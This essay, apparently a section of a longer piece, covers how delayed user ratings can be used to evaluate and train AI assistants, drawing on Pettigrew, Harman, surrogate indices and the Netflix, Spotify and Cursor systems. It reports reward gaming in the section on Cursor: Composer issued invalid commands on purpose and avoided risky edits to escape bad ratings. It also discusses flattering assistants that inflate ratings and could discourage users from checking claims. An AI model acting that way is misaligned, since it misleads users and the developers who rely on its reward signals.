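*Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) discusses one of Pettigrew's examples. Fernando can sign up irreversibly to a pension scheme that will give 10% of his payments to charity. He wants to do this now, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Suppose he now values giving at 6 and the portraits at 2, while his retired self will value giving at 3 and the portraits at 8. With equal weights, the portraits average 5 and giving averages 4.5. If his present self gets 60% of the weight, giving averages 4.8 and the portraits 4.4.

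The result depends on the weights, and the formula requires only that they add up to one. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who resemble the present one, which favours giving to charity. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. Under the same rule, she should buy the portraits, although her later values are arguably better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people.

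A developer who averages a user's immediate and delayed ratings is using a version of this formula with equal weights. That may be a fair compromise if the user's values have changed, but it makes no sense if she has corrected a mistake. If she gives an answer five stars because she thinks the ferry runs on Tuesdays, and one star after learning that it doesn't, the average is three stars, a rating she never had reason to give. Pettigrew's own theory avoids this problem because it combines the values of different selves but uses only the present self's beliefs about the facts.

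### The tutor, the companion and the unwelcome answer

A student who wants to pass an algebra exam uses an AI tutor that won't give her the answers. She resents it all term but is grateful a year later. If she passed, her later rating deserves more weight, because she still values her original goal and now knows she reached it. But her gratitude doesn't show that she would have failed with a tutor that gave answers, so a researcher would need to compare her with similar students who used one.

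The case changes if the tutor also turned a would-be painter into someone who loves mathematics. It then resembles Harman's example of a woman who doesn't mind being lazy but knows that joining the army reserves would teach her to value toughness. She would be glad she had joined, but Harman denies that this is a good reason to join. Adding up the moments doesn't settle the student's case either, because the total may be negative up to the exam but positive once it includes the later years of mathematics.

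A person might give a companion chatbot five stars in January and again in December, even though by December she can't get through an evening without it. The agreement between her ratings shouldn't reassure us, because she came to need the chatbot through liking it, and that need now keeps her rating high. Her earlier and later selves both approve, so Pettigrew's formula would give a favorable result whatever the weights. Harman's list is more useful here. If the December rating comes from attachment, it is poor evidence that starting to use the chatbot was a good idea, though it isn't evidence of harm.

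Moment-by-moment reports could help if they also cover the hours she spends without the chatbot. If one hour a day with it feels like +4, but nine other hours that used to feel neutral now each feel like −1 because she misses it, her daily total is −5, even though she loves the chatbot. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that neglecting how long feelings last helps explain why some addicts don't regret their addiction. For an isolated person whose other hours were already bad, the same chatbot might raise the total. A researcher can't tell these two people apart from their star ratings.

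Frank advice can be rated poorly both immediately and later. Suppose a man asks an assistant about the café he wants to open, and it tells him that he would probably lose his savings. He drops the plan and gives the reply one star. A year later, he still has his savings and similar cafés nearby have closed, but he gives the reply one star again. If he doesn't know about the closures, telling him may change his rating.

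If he does know, the next step is to ask what the star is for. Harman distinguishes wishing you had chosen differently from recognising something bad about your choice. The user may be glad he took the advice and still hate how the assistant put it. The case is harder if he wishes he had opened the café anyway. Harman leaves open whether someone can reasonably regret a choice that was right and was best in every way they should care about. But perhaps the choice wasn't best for this user, because he cared more about trying than about the money. In that case, a researcher who says the advice helped him would be judging it by its effect on his finances.

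Kahneman and colleagues argue that choices that don't maximise people's own experience weaken the claim that people always know what is good for them. But they give other reasons not to overrule people, including the value of freedom and the risk that those in charge will abuse their power.

### Before calling one rating an error

A researcher who finds that students' ratings of the tutor rose from two stars to five has to decide what the stars are supposed to measure. If they measure how the lessons felt, the later rating relies on memory and can be wrong, whereas an early rating of whether the lessons helped is a forecast, which can also be wrong. Students asked a general question, such as "How good was the tutor?", can answer it in one sense the first time and in the other sense later, so neither rating need be wrong.

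The researcher can then estimate how much of the rise comes from knowledge and how much from forgetting. The researcher could show new students the exam results of earlier students before they rate the tutor in mid-term. If the new students give 4 stars on average, knowledge probably accounts for about two of the three extra stars. Former students could reread their transcripts and the comments they wrote at the time, then rate the tutor again. If their average drops from 5 to 4.5, forgetting probably accounts for another half star. These are rough estimates, partly because seeing exam results may also persuade students to value exams more.

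In this example, about half a star remains, and it may come from a change in what the students want. No fact about the tutor can show which of their preferences was correct. The researcher has to decide whether to use what students wanted when they signed up, what they want now, or some weighting of the two. The researcher also has to decide whether to count preferences that the tutor produced, since training on those would reward it for changing people. It is best to make these decisions before seeing the ratings, because otherwise a company can choose whichever moment makes its product look best.

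## How can a model learn from ratings that arrive late?

Suppose an assistant can give either of two replies to a common question about travelling in Sicily. On a five-point scale, people who follow reply B end up 0.2 points more satisfied than those who follow reply A. But A sounds more reassuring, and people who rate the replies immediately score it 0.3 points higher on average, however many ratings the developers collect. Ratings given after the trip are right on average but vary a lot between travellers, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

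The developers therefore have to choose between a biased signal and a noisy one. To detect B's lead, the number of late answers they need for each reply is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Here that gives 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 0.04 = 882 answers per reply. If 10% of people respond, the developers have to survey 8,820 travellers for each reply and wait for them to come home.

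If immediate ratings vary just as much, 392 per reply are enough to detect A's lead, which is false.

Developers who only want to pick the better reply need fewer late answers. With 185 per reply, B has the higher average 90% of the time, and with 18, about 66% of the time. Immediate ratings are the better choice when their bias is small. Here the bias is 0.5 points in A's favour. If it were only 0.1, B would have the higher average in the immediate ratings too, and developers could learn this within days.

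### Telling "no" from "not yet"

Some late outcomes are events, such as booking a trip. A traveller who hasn't booked ten days after a chat may book the next week or never. Online advertisers have the same problem, because people may buy something up to a month after clicking on an advertisement. Chapelle (2014) dealt with this in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* by adding a second model that predicts the delay.

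Suppose 40% of users eventually book the trip that the assistant planned, and half of those who will book do so within ten days, half of the rest within another ten, and so on. For a user who hasn't booked yet,

probability that she still will = p × s / (1 − p + p × s)

where p is the share who eventually book and s is the share of eventual bookers who haven't booked by now. After ten days this is 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%, so the developers should count her as a quarter of a "yes" and three quarters of a "no". After 30 days it is about 8%.

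In practice, the developers don't know p or the typical delay at the start. They can estimate both in a loop:

1. Guess the booking rate and the delay.
2. Use the formula to work out how likely each silent user is to book later.
3. Estimate the rate and the delay again, counting silent users as fractions.
4. Repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Treating every user who hasn't booked yet as a "no" would penalise new replies. After ten days, only 20% of the users in this example have booked. An older itinerary with a true booking rate of 36% would show 31.5% after 30 days, so it would look better than the newer one although it is worse. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* reports that some advertising systems record a "no" immediately and add a "yes" if the user later buys. The original "no" stays in the data, so 100 users would eventually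 produce 100 noes and 40 yeses, and the booking rate would look like 29% instead of 40%.

*A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) uses weights instead. After ten days, each of the 20 bookings would count twice, because half of the eventual bookings are still to come, and each of the 80 users who haven't booked yet would count as 0.75. The weighted rate is then 40 out of 100, which matches the true rate.

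Waiting a month would avoid the guesswork but leave the model out of date. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that, in a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, 58.7% of purchases and similar actions came on the first day and the rest were spread over a long period.

These corrections depend on the delay staying the same. If a new version of the assistant encourages people to compare prices first, they may take twice as long to book. After ten days, about 12% would have booked, and the developers would estimate a final rate of 23% when the true rate is still 40%. The method also works better for events, such as bookings, than for ratings. A traveller who hasn't answered a survey hasn't given a low rating, and modelling how slowly people reply doesn't remove non-response bias.

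### Predicting the late outcome from early signals

Economists often want to know what a programme does to people's earnings decades later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, a paper they first circulated in 2019, combine several early measurements into a prediction of the late outcome. Each of these measurements is a *surrogate*. For an AI assistant, the method would work like this:

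1. Find past users whose early signals and late ratings are both on record. The signals might be the immediate rating, whether the user saved the itinerary and whether she had to correct it.
2. Fit a model that predicts the late rating from those signals.
3. Randomly assign new users to the old or new version of the assistant, and record only their early signals.
4. Predict each new user's late rating and compare the two groups' averages.

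If the model predicts the late rating from a weighted sum of the signals, the new version's estimated effect on the late rating is the sum of its effects on each signal, each multiplied by that signal's weight. Suppose an extra star at the end of the chat adds 0.6 to the predicted late rating, and saving the itinerary adds 0.5. A version that raises immediate ratings by 0.1 stars and the share of saved itineraries by 10 percentage points then has a predicted effect of 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11 on the late rating.

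The key assumption, which Athey and colleagues call surrogacy, is that the new version affects the late rating only through the recorded signals. Once we know a user's signals, knowing which version she used should not help predict her late rating. The signals must also predict late ratings in the new experiment the same way they did in the past data. Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions, combined with fair assignment to the two groups, cannot be tested with the data the method uses, so developers can check them only by collecting late outcomes too.

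Athey and colleagues used early outcomes to predict the long-term effect of a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside, used data from three other places to link early and late outcomes, and then predicted Riverside's results. With six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of direct measurement. The prediction is less noisy because it leaves out changes in people's lives that are unrelated to the early outcomes.

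That precision can mislead because the margin of error can be narrow even when the assumptions are wrong, as Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating for the Long Term*. Their paper summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who preferred simple surrogates they could explain to colleagues. Often the best surrogate was the early value of the outcome itself.

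Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used the first 14 days of 200 Netflix experiments with recommendations to predict the results at 63 days. About 95% of the conclusions matched those from the full period. But about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so always answering "no clear effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The outcome was also a daily average that included the first 14 days, which made agreement more likely. Decisions based on the early predictions would have launched 65% of the changes that deserved a launch after 63 days, and none that turned out to be significantly harmful.

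Missing a third of the good changes may be worth it if developers can run many more short experiments. The Netflix researchers calculate that developers would need to run about 53% more experiments to get the same total benefit, and two-week tests could let them run up to four times as many.

### How flattery breaks the prediction

Most participants in the workshop agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run. They were mainly thinking of business measures, such as daily users. The exceptions included changes to content quality, which are closest to the difference between a frank assistant and a flattering one. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. Facebook removed some quality checks, including one for clickbait, from one group's feed. Most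 measures of that group's activity were higher after one month, but its activity was lower after two years. Sigerson and colleagues add that there is still little public evidence on how often such reversals happen.

Suppose developers fit a surrogate index to the users of a frank travel assistant. Satisfied users usually had a good plan, so each extra star at the end of the chat goes with 0.6 extra stars after the trip. The next version flatters its users. This raises immediate ratings by 0.5 but lowers late ratings by 0.1, because people ask fewer questions about a plan the assistant has praised. The index predicts that late ratings will rise by 0.3, an error of 0.4. If further training triples the flattery and its effects, the index predicts a rise of 0.9 when late ratings have actually fallen by 0.3, an error of 1.2.

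In the shopping experiment with 200 people, an index based only on immediate ratings would have given the honest and misleading assistants about the same score, although their hindsight ratings differed by more than a point.

Recording more early signals can help a model predict ratings that arrive late. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks to predict purchases. The prediction works for informative advertisements but fails for clickbait, which attracts clicks from people who don't want the product. Recording how long visitors stay on the site would reduce the error. An AI developer could record whether a user checked a claim or came back to correct it. But once the assistant trains on the new signal, it can learn to influence that signal too, for example by discouraging users from checking claims.

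An index can also fail when the assistant doesn't flatter users. Experienced travellers may rate an assistant highly because they know what to ask, and also have good trips because they know how to travel. Early ratings then predict late ones partly because of who the users are, so a change that raises early ratings will help users less than the index suggests. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that, with this kind of error, short-term engagement can even rise while long-term retention falls.

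Developers can catch both kinds of error by *recalibrating*, which means collecting late ratings for each new version and comparing them with the index's predictions. To detect an error of 0.4, they need about 220 late ratings from each of the two versions. They can then refit the index with the new data, but a single weight for satisfaction won't fit both versions if users give stars for good plans in one and for compliments in the other. In that case, they would need to measure flattery in the replies separately or correct each version's average.

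An even better method is to learn the weights from past randomized experiments, by checking which early changes led to late ones. Few companies can do this, because they need at least as many long experiments as there are signals in the index. Companies also tend to stop experiments that are going badly, so they have less evidence about how the index responds to harmful changes.

### Updating as the outcome unfolds

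A surrogate index makes its prediction at one moment, but evidence about a trip arrives bit by bit. The traveller saves the plan, books two of the hotels, cancels one and eventually comes home. A *bandit* method can use each piece of evidence as it arrives. Bandits choose repeatedly among options, learn from the results and choose the better options more often.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for learning from delayed feedback, developed for podcast recommendations at Spotify. The company wanted to recommend shows that listeners would return to over 60 days, which nobody can observe for a show that came out last week. The method estimates each show's long-term appeal and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. It starts from how early and late listening were related for older shows, then revises the estimate and reduces the uncertainty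 as each day's listening data arrives. To choose a show, it draws a random value from each show's plausible range and recommends the show with the highest value, so shows with uncertain estimates still get recommended sometimes.

Each revised estimate is an average of the previous estimate and the new evidence, weighted towards whichever is more precise. Suppose itineraries with three towns start with an expected late rating of 3.5, give or take 0.5. Early signals suggest 4.0 with the same uncertainty, so the estimate becomes 3.75, give or take 0.35. Later, ratings from real trips average 3.2, give or take 0.2. If the errors are independent, the estimate falls to about 3.3. The early estimate was too high and affected recommendations for a while, but the late ratings could correct it because the method had accounted for its uncertainty.

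In simulations with Spotify data, a new method that used partial results did almost as well as one that learned every result immediately. A method that used only whether listeners returned on the second day did much worse. The new method also did much worse without what it had learned from older shows, which suggests that it would be of limited use to a company with no history of late outcomes.

Spotify then tested learning from partial feedback in an experiment with hundreds of millions of users, comparing it with a system that waited the full 60 days. For recently released shows, listeners tried the recommended podcast nearly 30% more often, and measures of listening over the next 60 days rose by more than 50%. Across all shows, the number of days on which people listened rose by 7%, although they tried slightly fewer new ones. This version always ranked shows by its best estimate, without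 deliberate exploration, so the experiment supports learning from partial results but doesn't test the full bandit.

An assistant is harder to improve this way because it writes a new reply each time, while Spotify recommends the same podcast to thousands of people. Developers would have to group replies by type, separating, for example, two-town itineraries from three-town ones. People may also return to a podcast or a flattering chatbot without being better off.

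### What Netflix and Cursor do

Netflix wants members to stay subscribed, but finds it impractical to train its recommender directly on retention. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes rewarding the recommender for a combination of other signals, such as a member playing a show, finishing it and giving it a thumbs-up. Members can take weeks to finish a show, and many never give a thumbs-up. Netflix therefore predicts the missing signals from the ones it has, trains on both and improves the predictions as more feedback arrives.

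Pan and colleagues admit that filling in missing signals with predictions adds no new information, since the predictions come from feedback already observed, but they find it easier to define a sensible reward when every signal has a value. They also report that a technically better model can score higher on this reward and still leave members less satisfied in the long run. When that happens, they revise the reward and run another experiment.

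Coding assistants are well suited to training on later signals because the software can track whether a programmer keeps the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, dated March 2026 by Daily Dose of DS) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this for its model Composer. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, trains the model on them, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

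Composer also found ways to avoid bad ratings. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor began counting invalid commands as failures and changed the reward for edits. Both tricks depended on how the reward treated missing outcomes, and any system that waits for late feedback will have to decide how to treat them too.

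Most of this feedback arrives within an hour of the edit. Cursor also has a longer-term measure, the "Keep Rate", which is the share of the agent's code that remains after fixed intervals (Heule and Katz, *Continually improving our agent harness*). Cursor uses it to compare versions of the software around the model, and Heule and Katz don't describe it as a training reward. In some respects it would be a better reward than a thumbs-up, because a programmer who rewrites the code has found something wrong with it. But code can also survive because nobody has read it, and good code can disappear when the project changes direction.

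### Links, consent and models that no longer exist

A programmer's edit is easy to trace to the reply that produced it, but a holiday may follow twenty replies, a guidebook and advice from a friend, so it is hard to tell how much any one reply contributed. Developers can avoid tracing each reply by randomly assigning users to different versions of the assistant and comparing their trips, but an improvement that affects only some trips has a smaller effect on the average. If a change raises ratings by 0.2 on only one trip in ten, the average rises by 0.02, and developers need 88,200 answers per version to detect it, instead of the 882 they would need if it affected every trip.

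They also have to connect a late rating to an old conversation, which means storing a user identifier for months. Participants in the BITE study had agreed to let an extension look for related emails, but ordinary users may not want a company to read their bookings to improve its chatbot. Asking them what happened is less intrusive. People who agree to either may differ from those who refuse, so requiring consent can bias the ratings just as non-response does. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss privacy or consent in their post.

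By the time a late rating arrives, the developers may have replaced the model. Cursor could release 144 versions in 30 days at a rate of one every five hours. Jackson and colleagues prefer feedback on the current version, partly because training on older data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Developers can still learn from old ratings which kinds of plan worked out, provided the new model writes similar plans. They can also keep a small group of users on one version until the results come in, as platforms do in long experiments, though those users miss any improvements.

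### A design that uses both kinds of rating

A company can use both the biased ratings and the noisy ones. It can ask everyone for an immediate rating, survey a random sample of users again after the outcome, and use the data from people who gave both ratings to correct the other immediate ratings. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) cites work by Kallus and Mao on the precision that experiments gain when they include people with only short-term results alongside people with long-term ones.

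For each reply or version, the corrected average is

late average in the sample + slope × (immediate average for everyone − immediate average in the sample)

where the slope is how much the late rating rises, within the sample, for each extra immediate star. The last part adjusts for a sample that happened to be a little easier or harder to please than everyone else. For replies A and B, with a slope of 0.6, the results might be:

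| | Immediate average, everyone | Immediate average, sample | Late average, sample | Corrected late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 4.30 | 4.35 | 3.63 | 3.60 |
| Reply B | 4.00 | 3.95 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

A still scores 0.3 higher than B on the immediate ratings, but B scores 0.2 higher on the corrected averages. A's extra charm doesn't distort the comparison, because each reply's corrected average is based on the late ratings, with only small adjustments from the immediate ones.

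This saves more late answers when the two ratings agree more closely. If their correlation within each reply is 0.6, the developers need about 565 late answers per reply instead of 882, as long as they have many more immediate ones. If it is 0.3, they still need about 803.

The sample has to come from all users, including those who never rate anything. For them, developers can use other early signals, such as whether the user saved the plan. It also makes sense to survey fewer people and try harder to reach them. Getting 565 answers takes about 940 invitations at a 60% response rate, compared with 5,650 at 10%. The people who answer are also likely to be more typical at the higher rate.

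To train on late ratings, developers can fit a second model that predicts how far they will fall below immediate ones for different kinds of reply, and subtract that gap from the reward. This takes more data than applying one average correction to every reply, since developers need enough late ratings for each kind. They should refit the correction for every major version, because training will favour replies that the last correction left overrated. They should also keep some late ratings out of training to check whether people who follow the new version's advice are more satisfied.
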